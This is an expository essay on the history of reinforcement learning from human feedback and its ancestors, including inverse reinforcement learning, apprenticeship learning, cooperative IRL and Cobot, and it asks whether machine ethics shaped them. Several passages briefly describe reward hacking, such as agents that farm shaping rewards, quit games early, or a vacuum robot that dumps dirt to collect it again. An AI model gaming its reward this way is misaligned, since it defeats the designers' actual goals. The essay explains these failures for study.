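# The technical ancestors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether machine ethics was among their sources

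## Background: learning from human judgement, machine ethics, and how influence can be shown

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare or rate samples of that behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system then learns to behave in ways the second model predicts people will favour. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, and the technique has been well known since.

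The technical ancestors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are older and less famous. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Systems such as TAMER (2009) learn from the approval or disapproval of a person watching them act. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces numerical scores with judgements that one behaviour is better than another. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons to train deep neural networks, and later work on RLHF usually cites their paper as its starting point.

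Over roughly the same two decades, a small group of philosophers and computer scientists built a field called machine ethics, which aims to give machines moral judgement. Some of them proposed that a machine might learn right from wrong by being rewarded for good conduct, which sounds much like RLHF. Determining whether RLHF or its ancestors took anything from machine ethics requires some knowledge of the history of both.

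### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the scheme with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the two actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat at first switches the heater at random, making the temperature swing wildly, but over many attempts it settles on a sensible policy, such as turning the heater on whenever the room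 is below 70. Researchers call the sequence of states and actions a trajectory, and a short piece of it a segment.

The agent's aim is a high total over time, and later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, which gives the discounted return:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

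Suppose the room starts at 65°F, the heater adds two degrees a step, and γ is 0.9. With the heater on, the room passes through 65, 67, 69 and 71 degrees, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the return over the four steps is 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.54. A thermostat that never turns the heater on receives no reward. Turning it on at the first step brings no immediate reward, but it is still the right action because it leads to later rewards. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the formal goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

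In this procedure, the agent learns what the designer wants only through the reward function. The thermostat's reward function is very easy to write, yet it leaves out the fuel bill and the wear on a heater that clicks on and off every few seconds. The gaps get worse for harder tasks. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what a suitable reward function would be for a household robot, or for a car in a busy city. If the designer rewards only final success, the agent has very little to learn from, because it may almost never succeed by accident. Adding smaller rewards along the way, called reward shaping, risks producing an agent that collects them and never does the job. The survey cites agents that did this, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. This kind of failure is called reward hacking.

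Human feedback partly solves the problem, because a person who cannot define good driving can often recognise it. But the learned reward is still a proxy, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute over whether agents will learn to exploit errors in human judgement as they already exploit errors in hand-written rewards.

### RLHF in three steps, and its place today

The standard recipe for language models follows InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI published in 2022. It starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Engineers first train the base model further on requests paired with good responses, so that it learns the question-and-answer format.

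The second step produces the reward model. People see two or more responses to the same prompt and say which is better, and engineers fit a model that gives every response a single score. The usual assumption, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons in statistics, is that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

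$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged.

In the third step, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because optimising hard against an imperfect reward model tends to exploit its errors. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

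This version drops much of what made the thermostat problem sequential. The model receives one prompt and writes one response, the whole response gets one score, and there is normally no next state and no discounting. The older work in games and robotics mostly kept the full problem, with many steps and delayed consequences. The name RLHF therefore covers rather different methods, so a comparison with machine ethics has to look at each ancestor separately.

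In early 2023, RLHF was most of what people meant by "post-training", the training after a model has learned from a large body of web text. By September 2026, the date of Lambert's edition, it was one of several components. Instruction tuning teaches the model the format of its responses. Preference fine-tuning, where RLHF dominates, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest and fastest-moving of these, uses tasks such as mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, so the reward doesn't depend on human opinion. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, was trained at large scale on checkable problems, and its developers used reward models of general preferences only in a final stage that combined both kinds of reward. Some recipes from 2026 add a step in which several specialist models teach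 one final model.

Even within preference training, humans now make a smaller share of the judgements. Developers often ask another AI model which of two responses is better. Lambert estimates that such a judgement costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more. He finds that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, which companies still treat as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are less noisy but more systematically biased.

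### Machine ethics

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes an emerging field that seeks to implement moral decision-making in computers and robots. It distinguishes this field, which concerns what machines themselves do, from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with their computers. The field went by several names at first, among them machine morality, artificial morality and computational ethics.

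One of the founding texts of machine ethics is the 2000 paper "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent", by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. Allen was a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) says that a leading AI researcher had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically, and that an AI journal had just invited him to write an article. He was not an ethicist, so he recruited Varner, who was, and began by asking whether the theories of Kant or Bentham could be computed at all. This question about the limits of computation was very different from the engineers' complaint that rewards are tedious to write and easy to get wrong.

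Wendell Wallach helped to start two computer consulting companies, left them to write, and later chaired a working group on technology and ethics at Yale. In the interview *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), he recalls meeting Allen at a conference in Baden-Baden, where the two of them and Iva Smit, who had organised the workshop, began to work on what they then called machine morality. Meanwhile, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had adopted "machine ethics", the name that lasted. A symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 2005 brought together several early attempts at implementation. Wallach and Allen (2009) then published *Moral machines*, the field's best-known book, in which they complained that the software running autonomous systems was "ethically blind",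 meaning that it made decisions without moral reasoning.

*Artificial morality* (2005), a paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, sets a more modest goal than its vocabulary suggests. It aims to design agents that act as if they were moral agents, which leaves open whether a machine could be one. Wallach and his co-authors also placed machines on a chart with two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer has neither, and a thermostat has a very small amount of each. They used the term "operational morality" for cases where designers can foresee every situation and settle the right responses in advance, and "functional morality" for cases where they cannot, so the machine needs some capacity of its own to weigh what is at stake.

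The field's most widely used distinction is between two ways of supplying that capacity. A top-down approach starts from a moral theory or a set of rules, such as the utilitarian principle or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and programs the machine to apply it. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires moral behaviour without anyone writing down the rules. Wallach's 2009 magazine article *The Challenge of Moral Machines* describes a robot that learns by exploring various courses of action and receiving rewards for "morally praiseworthy behavior". Wallach also counted methods modelled on evolution as bottom-up, and expected theories of children's moral development to inspire more such methods.

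According to Allen, explicit rules can be used to explain a decision. But it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply without ambiguity, and a rule such as "maximise welfare" may demand more information than any machine could gather or process. Systems that learn can respond to new situations on limited information, but once they grow complex it is often unclear why they did what they did. Allen and Wallach favoured a hybrid of the two, in which a machine would be trained to have sound immediate reactions, then check the results against principles and retrain the reactions that had gone wrong. Allen admitted that the checking and retraining came close to science fiction. Wallach wrote that the learning algorithms of the day fell far short of even the learning seen in very young children. Machine ethicists built some small systems that learned from examples, but in 2009 moral learning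 by reward was mostly a proposal.

### Resemblance, descent and the evidence for each

The likeness to RLHF is clear enough that later writers have grouped the two together. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) turns the distinction drawn by Wallach and his co-authors into a continuum. It places both RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning at the fully bottom-up end, because in both methods the machine infers preferences from human behaviour or rankings and nobody has to state a moral principle. The hybrids in the middle include language models trained on written principles.

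This classification is reasonable, though it slightly overstates the moral content of RLHF. People who compare two chatbot responses often prefer one because it is clearer or better laid out, which is hardly a moral judgement. More importantly, the classification dates from 2023, six years after the paper by Christiano and colleagues. It establishes a resemblance between the two lines of work, but not the stronger claim of descent, that one took something from the other.

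The resemblance could also have arisen without one field influencing the other. Wallach's robot, which explores, receives rewards and learns, is effectively a reinforcement learning agent. If machine ethicists and the inventors of RLHF's ancestors both took the idea of learning from reward from computer science, their work would look similar because it shared a source. The two fields also shared a difficulty. Allen and colleagues observed that engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that moral behaviour has no clear specification. Reinforcement learning researchers had the same trouble with driving and housework. People who can recognise what they want but can't specify it may well arrive at learning from judgements independently.

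Four kinds of evidence can help to distinguish influence from coincidence. Citations are the easiest to check. A citation shows that the authors knew of a work and thought it worth acknowledging, although a missing one proves less. Stated motives show which problem the authors believed they were solving, and so whether they were thinking about moral questions at all. A shared co-author, supervisor or workshop shows how an idea could have travelled without being cited. Finally, the methods themselves can reveal an unacknowledged influence if they share something specific, such as an equation or a training procedure that appeared first in one literature and later in the other. Learning from human examples is too general to count, because much of machine learning does it.

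A source must also predate the work it influenced. Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000, the same year as the paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser. If machine ethics influenced that work, it must have done so through the field's few forerunners, such as Peter Danielson's "virtuous robots for virtual games" of 1992 or James Gips's essay "Towards the ethical robot" of 1995.

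Most of the remaining dates come from Kaufmann and colleagues. Charles Isbell and colleagues published an agent that learned from human rewards in 2001, before machine ethics had a settled name. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER in 2009, the same year as *Moral Machines*, so the book came too late to have prompted it, but the articles of 2005 and 2006 were early enough to have done so. Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. By 2017 the main texts of machine ethics had been in print for at least eight years, and Christiano and colleagues could have read any of them. A failure to mention the field is therefore more significant in their case than in Russell's. The label RLHF dates from 2021 and 2022. Christiano and colleagues wrote of preference-based reinforcement learning, so searching the older papers for the modern term will miss connections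 that do exist.

Going by the dates, machine ethics could also have borrowed from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was already a textbook subject when Allen and Wallach began to write about machines that learn to behave well, and inverse reinforcement learning was several years old by the 2005 symposium.

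## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function that would make the observed behaviour of someone who performs a task well optimal. Engineers can then train a machine on the inferred reward. Control engineers and economists had worked on versions of the problem for decades before Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave it this name.

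### Forerunners in control theory and economics

Control engineers write rules, called control laws, for steering machines such as aircraft. A control law does the same job as a policy. Instead of maximising a reward, engineers usually minimise a performance index, such as the squared distance from the intended course plus a penalty for fuel use. Ordinary optimal control derives the law from the index. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, took an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem as given, and looked for the criterion functions that lead to that policy. Richard Bellman was already the central figure in dynamic programming, the mathematics on which reinforcement learning rests.

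A year later Rudolf Kalman published the best-known version, *When Is a Linear System Optimal?* Kalman wanted to find every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. He solved the problem only for linear machines and linear laws that stay constant over time, with a quadratic index, one control variable, and a machine state that the engineer can measure in full. His central theorem concerns the "return difference", a measure of how feedback changes a signal travelling round the control loop. A stable law is optimal for some index exactly when the size of the return difference is at least one at every frequency. Such a law makes the system less sensitive to variations in its components.

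Obermayer and Muckler (1965) soon applied this to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They assumed that a person steering a machine is trying to optimise something and asked what it might be. Their data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the assumption. They also complained that designers, unable to define good performance mathematically, usually tried one performance index after another until the resulting controller looked good. The real criterion was the designer's judgement, and the index was only a means of adjusting the controller to satisfy it.

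Obermayer and Muckler also saw that if the engineer may choose any index, every control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some index, a difficulty IRL would face from the start. They therefore followed Kalman in ruling out definitions of optimality that no control engineer would accept.

Economists studying firms and households faced a similar problem, since they wanted to know what these were trying to achieve but could observe only what they did. "Structural estimation" of a decision process assumes that the decision-maker plans ahead rationally, then finds the costs and benefits that best explain the recorded decisions. In a well-known 1987 study, John Rust used the records of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, to estimate the costs its maintenance manager weighed when deciding whether to replace engines. The purpose was to explain people's decisions and predict how they would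 respond to price changes, not to give the estimated costs to a machine.

### Russell's question and the first algorithms

Russell (1998) introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, three pages written to accompany a conference talk. Most of the talk was about agents that cannot observe everything relevant to their decisions, which was also the subject of *Uncertain Learning Agents*, Russell's summary of an invited talk the year before. Russell also discussed whether reinforcement learning is a good model of how animals and people learn. Testing that idea requires knowing an animal's reward function, which cannot be observed directly and has to be inferred from the animal's behaviour.

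Russell acknowledged that econometricians had already addressed the question, and cited Rust and the macroeconomist Thomas Sargent. His other references on behaviour are mostly to work in biology, on foraging bees, birdsong, and the speed at which horses change from a trot to a gallop, and none is to Kalman. Later courses, such as one at Stanford University, cite Kalman's paper and the first IRL algorithms together as the origin of the method. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but there is better evidence that the economists influenced Russell's first statement of the problem, since he cited them.

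Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and gave two reasons for wanting them. One was the scientific aim of finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. A bee, for example, might weigh flight time and the risk of predators as well as the nectar it collects, though a modeller may assume that nectar is its only reward. The other was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill by inferring the reward function of someone who has it.

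Their main result describes every reward function that fits a given policy. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a list of numbers *R*, one for each state. Let *P*\* be the table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state when the expert acts, and let *P*ₐ be the same table for some other action *a*. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when

$$(P_* - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

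where *I* is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. The part $(I - \gamma P_*)^{-1} R$ is the value of each state, meaning the discounted return that the expert can expect from there onwards. Multiplying it by a table of probabilities gives the average value of the next state. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expert's action leads on average to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of robotics lectures, derives this from the standard definition of an optimal policy. The immediate reward drops out of the comparison, because the agent collects it whatever it does next.

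### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

A world with two states, A and B, shows how weak this condition is. In each state, the agent can either stay or switch to the other. The expert always moves to B and stays there.

Staying in B for ever is worth R(B) + γR(B) + γ²R(B) and so on, which adds up to R(B)/(1 − γ). Starting in A is worth R(A) now, plus the value of B discounted by one step:

$$V(B) = \frac{R(B)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V(A) = R(A) + \gamma V(B)$$

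In both states the expert's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A, so the policy is optimal if V(B) is at least as large as V(A). Subtracting one from the other gives

$$V(B) - V(A) = (1-\gamma)V(B) - R(A) = R(B) - R(A)$$

The only condition is R(B) ≥ R(A). Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy it, as do 1 and 2, −2 and −1, or 10 and 10.01. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, because going to B is then no worse than going to A. Watching the expert for longer doesn't narrow the choice of reward, since the expert will only do the same thing again.

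The ambiguity matters when the machine has to do more than repeat what the expert did, and much of the appeal of IRL is that a reward function should carry over to new situations. Rewards of 1 and 2 explain the original behaviour as well as rewards of −2 and −1. Suppose someone now adds a state C, with a reward of zero, which the machine can reach from B. A machine that has inferred the first pair of rewards will stay in B, while one that has inferred the second will leave for C as soon as it can and remain there.

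Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and treated it as the key issue. From all the rewards that fit, they chose the one that makes the expert's policy look most clearly better than the alternatives. For each state, they took the gap between the value the expert's action leads to and the value the best alternative action leads to. They then maximised the sum of these gaps, with a cap on the size of any single reward. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the total size of all the rewards, because they considered simpler reward functions preferable. Every part of this is linear or easy to rewrite in linear form, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

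In the two-state world, the gap is R(B) − R(A) in both states. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the program returns −1 for A and +1 for B if λ is below 2. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the gaps and the program returns zero for both. The expert's behaviour contains no evidence that A is unpleasant; the −1 comes entirely from the rule for breaking ties.

The experiments were small. One used a five-by-five grid in which the agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Another used the "mountain car", a standard test in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to build up speed. On the grid, the inferred reward came close to the true one. Shaz-5 reports the same result in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation. The researchers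 could check the inferred rewards in these tests because they had written the true ones themselves, which isn't possible with a bee or a human driver, whose true reward is unknown.

### Apprenticeship learning and the driving simulator

Four years later, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng got around the ambiguity by aiming for a machine that performs as well as the expert, whether or not it finds the expert's true reward.

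They wanted a practical way to teach machines tasks whose rewards are hard to specify. A driver on a highway balances a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, a preference for one lane, a reluctance to change lanes too often and much else. Both authors could drive, but they doubted that they could put an exact weight on each of these. They had heard of similar difficulties from engineers in industry, who adjusted rewards by hand until the behaviour looked right, much as Kalman's contemporaries had adjusted their performance indices. People teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating it, and the two authors proposed teaching machines the same way.

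Other researchers had already trained machines to copy demonstrations directly, by learning which action the expert takes in each situation. But highway traffic is different every time, so copying the expert's exact path would cause a crash. Abbeel and Ng argued that it is better to learn the reward function, because it is the most compact and transferable description of a task.

They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features the engineer has chosen, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something. If φ(s) is the list of features in state *s* and *w* is the list of weights, then the reward is *w* · φ(s). The expected return of a policy π then splits into two parts:

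$$V(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\right]$$

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the amounts of each feature it is expected to accumulate over time, with later moments discounted. They do not depend on the weights, and an observer can estimate the expert's feature expectations by watching the expert act. If the machine accumulates nearly the same amount of every feature as the expert, the two earn nearly the same return, whatever the expert's weights are. If the distance between their feature expectations is at most ε and the weight vector has length at most 1, their returns differ by at most ε.

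The algorithm begins with a random policy. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It adds this policy to the earlier ones and repeats the process until no choice of weights gives the expert a lead of more than ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, which depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The designer can then test the policies and pick an acceptable one, or let the algorithm blend them.

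Abbeel and Ng first tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, only a few of which carried a reward. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. Simpler methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more demonstrations or never reached that level.

The driving simulator is the better-known test. The car travels at 56 miles an hour, faster than all the traffic, and cannot brake, so avoiding a collision sometimes means leaving the road. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all, and the "nasty" one hits as many cars as possible. The collision results were as follows.

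| Driving style | Collision measure, human driver | Collision measure, learned policy | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The learned policies reproduced every style. The inferred weights mostly make sense too, though Abbeel and Ng stressed that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. The last row shows why this caution was necessary. That driver was indifferent to other cars and hit them only because they were in the way, yet the weight on collisions is slightly positive, which wrongly implies a mild preference for hitting them.

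Wallach's imagined robot was to receive rewards for morally praiseworthy conduct. In the nasty driving styles, by contrast, the demonstrator crashes into other cars on purpose and the algorithm learns to do the same. This counts as a success because the aim was to show that the algorithm could pick up any style. The procedure does not distinguish a good driver from a dangerous one, which leaves that judgement entirely to whoever chooses the demonstrator.

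A machine that matches the expert also inherits the expert's mistakes. In 2007 Umar Syed and Robert Schapire recast the problem as a game in which one player picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights least favourable to it. If the designer can say in advance which features are desirable, the resulting policy can sometimes do better than the expert.

### Maximum entropy: allowing for imperfect experts

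People do not behave optimally, and if an algorithm assumed that they did, a single careless lane change would rule out every sensible reward function. Two groups therefore assumed that the expert is only probably right. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir (2007) assigned a probability to each possible reward function and updated these probabilities with every action they observed. Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the probability distribution that agrees with the data and assumes as little else as possible.

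In a world without chance, the maximum-entropy method makes the probability of a trajectory ζ grow exponentially with its total reward:

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{R(\zeta')}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. If a driver has two routes and one is better by a single unit of reward, the driver takes it about 73% of the time, rising to about 95% if it is better by three units. Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed trajectories most probable. At the best fit, the model's average features equal the expert's, so the newer method keeps Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching features. When the environment involves chance, the formula needs a correction. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain the corrected version, maximum causal entropy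 IRL, in a primer.

This rules out a reward of zero everywhere. In the two-state world, that reward makes all paths equally likely, so the chance of seeing the expert make the same ten choices in a row is 1 in 1,024. A reward that favours B makes those choices far more probable. But if the expert never errs, the fit keeps improving as the gap between R(B) and R(A) grows, as if the expert's preference were infinitely strong, so the size of rewards must still be limited in some way. Adding the same amount to both rewards also still changes nothing when all the paths have the same length.

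Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a real road network with hundreds of thousands of states, far more than the 25-square grids used in some earlier experiments. They used drivers' GPS records and about 20 features of the roads to infer which kinds of route the drivers preferred. The model could suggest routes, and it could predict a driver's destination from the first part of a journey.

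With only two trajectories to choose between, the formula above reduces exactly to the Bradley-Terry curve used in reward models for language models. But both are instances of a model of choice that statisticians and economists had used for decades, so we can't tell from the curve alone how closely RLHF descends from IRL.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Until then, IRL was a method for studying behaviour or passing on skills. In 2016 a Berkeley group that included Russell and Abbeel presented it as part of an answer to the problem of giving a machine the right objective, which they called the value alignment problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people who build a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one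 they really want. The paper then gives the examples of King Midas and a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for each bit of dirt it picks up, and so learns to dump the dirt and collect it again.

Russell argued in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that, because nobody seems to know how to program the right objective, a robot should learn what people care about by watching and interacting with them.

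Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using ordinary IRL for this. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning and adopts that person's reward function will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. That is easy to fix. The second, which is harder to fix, is that ordinary IRL assumes the person acts as though nobody were watching, and efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach. Ordinary IRL doesn't allow for a lesson in which the person points out where the spare beans are and explains what the buttons do, and the robot asks questions.

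They therefore described the situation as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Because the payoffs are identical, both players gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so nobody has to program these as separate goals. Such games are generally very hard to solve, but this one reduces to a simpler problem with one decision-maker because the reward function is the human's only private information. The robot can then act optimally by tracking the current state and the probability of each possible reward function.

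The worked example involves paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. It starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot will make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes only that θ is below 0.5, so it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 in the demonstration but gains 4.1 afterwards.

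The same arithmetic gives the range of θ in which teaching is worthwhile. Making one of each leads to a total value of 1 + 50 = 51, while making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). These values are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45, which is the lower limit. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.55. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between these limits, whereas an expert in the old sense would do so only when θ was exactly one half.

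Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea in a simulated grid where some places are worth more than others. A demonstrator who maximises reward goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. An instructive demonstrator also visits the other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot performed clearly better after instructive demonstrations. It did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was good but not perfect. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiments give no direct evidence for the paper's prediction that experienced users will shape their demonstrations to teach.

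"Value" here means whatever the human's reward function contains, whether or not it is moral. In the example, it is a preference for office supplies. If a human enjoyed ramming other cars, a robot that helped ram them would be perfectly aligned under this definition. Machine ethicists, by contrast, wanted a machine that takes moral considerations into account, presumably even against its user's wishes. The Berkeley group mentioned that a robot might one day serve several people with competing objectives, but left this for later work.

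### Citations and careers

The reference lists fit this reading. Russell's 1998 abstract has 23 references, on probabilistic reasoning, reinforcement learning, animal behaviour and economics. The closest to moral philosophy is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's general textbook on trade-offs between objectives. Russell cites neither Danielson's virtuous robots nor Gips's ethical robot, though both were in print by then. Their absence is weak evidence by itself, since both were obscure and Russell had only three pages.

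Abbeel and Ng cite 14 works, which cover robots that imitate people, the biomechanics of arm movement, optimisation, statistical learning theory and reinforcement learning. Again, none is from machine ethics, although the paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser had been out for four years. For Ng and Russell, the evidence is the two purposes they stated, neither of which is moral. A likelier source of their interest is an earlier paper with Daishi Harada, in which they worked out which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. That question is closely related to the ambiguity of inferred rewards.

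The 2016 reference list is the most informative, because the paper was about human values and could have drawn on a mature literature on moral machines. The concern about machines with wrong objectives comes from Wiener's essay "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The comparison with an employer who rewards the wrong thing comes from economists. Most of the other works among the 26 references deal with IRL, the theory of teaching, and games with hidden information. None is by Allen, Wallach or the Andersons. Russell had commented on machine ethics in 2015, so ignorance of the field is an unlikely explanation. The omission looks more like a judgement that the field had little to contribute to this particular problem.

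The people involved came from computer science. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell worked on rationality, decision-making and machine learning before he became interested in alignment. Abbeel took part in both the technical and the safety-minded phases of IRL. He wrote the 2004 paper with Ng at Stanford and the 2016 paper with Russell's group at Berkeley. Anca Dragan had worked on robot motion that makes intentions easy to read, which is close to the idea of an instructive demonstration. Neither paper has a philosopher or a machine ethicist among its authors.

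The funding reflects the change of motive. The 2004 paper acknowledges support from DARPA, the American military research agency. The 2016 paper acknowledges DARPA as well as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell co-founded, according to Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. Both the work's concern for human values and its new funders came from the debate about the risks of advanced AI.

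## Learning from human reward: Cobot, TAMER and COACH

Inverse reinforcement learning usually needs someone who can perform the task. Few people can fly a helicopter, even in a simulator, but many can tell whether a machine is flying it well. Learning from human reward relies on this easier skill of judging performance. A person watches an agent act and signals approval or disapproval, perhaps by pressing a key or saying "good" or "bad", and the agent changes its behaviour accordingly.

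The first researchers treated learning from human reward as ordinary reinforcement learning with a person in place of the reward function. But people do not give praise the way a reward function produces numbers, and much of the later work addresses this difference.

### Cobot

LambdaMOO, founded in 1990, was a text-only online world where users typed what their characters said and did. A software agent called Cobot had operated there since 1999 and was popular for its reports on who talked to whom. In May 2000 its designers, most of them at AT&T Labs, gave it the ability to learn from users. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) explain in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that they wanted Cobot to act unprompted in ways people would find useful or amusing. They doubted that anyone could write rules for this, and expected any such rules to become outdated as tastes changed.

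Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, remark on how quiet the room was, or quote a sentence from the sports pages of the *Boston Globe*. It could also start a "roll call", a local game in which everyone who was tired of Monica Lewinsky, for example, said so in turn. Users could type commands to reward or punish it. Cobot also treated some gestures already common in LambdaMOO as weaker signals, so a hug counted as mild approval and a spanking as mild disapproval.

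Cobot's designers also had to decide whose approval counted. They ran a separate learning process for each user, from that user's feedback alone, and Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies learned from whoever was present. They expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training and did not want those people's tastes to dominate. This was an early, practical answer to the problem of serving several people with competing wishes, which the Berkeley group in 2016 left for later work.

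Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues reported in *Cobot* (2001) that the average reward fell over this period, which would normally mean that the agent had failed to learn. They argued that average reward was the wrong measure, because users grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback.

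The better evidence comes from individual users. When a user had clear preferences, Cobot learned a policy that matched them, and its behaviour changed noticeably when its most dedicated trainers were in the room. But many users showed no clear preference for any action, and nobody could repeat the experiment because the community kept changing.

### How people teach a simulated robot

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, at the MIT Media Lab, then studied the people who give the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) tested the assumption behind systems like Cobot that a person's reward is compatible with the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers asked people with no special training to teach a simulated robot a task in a virtual kitchen. The robot added the person's reward to the task's own reward and tried to maximise the discounted total.

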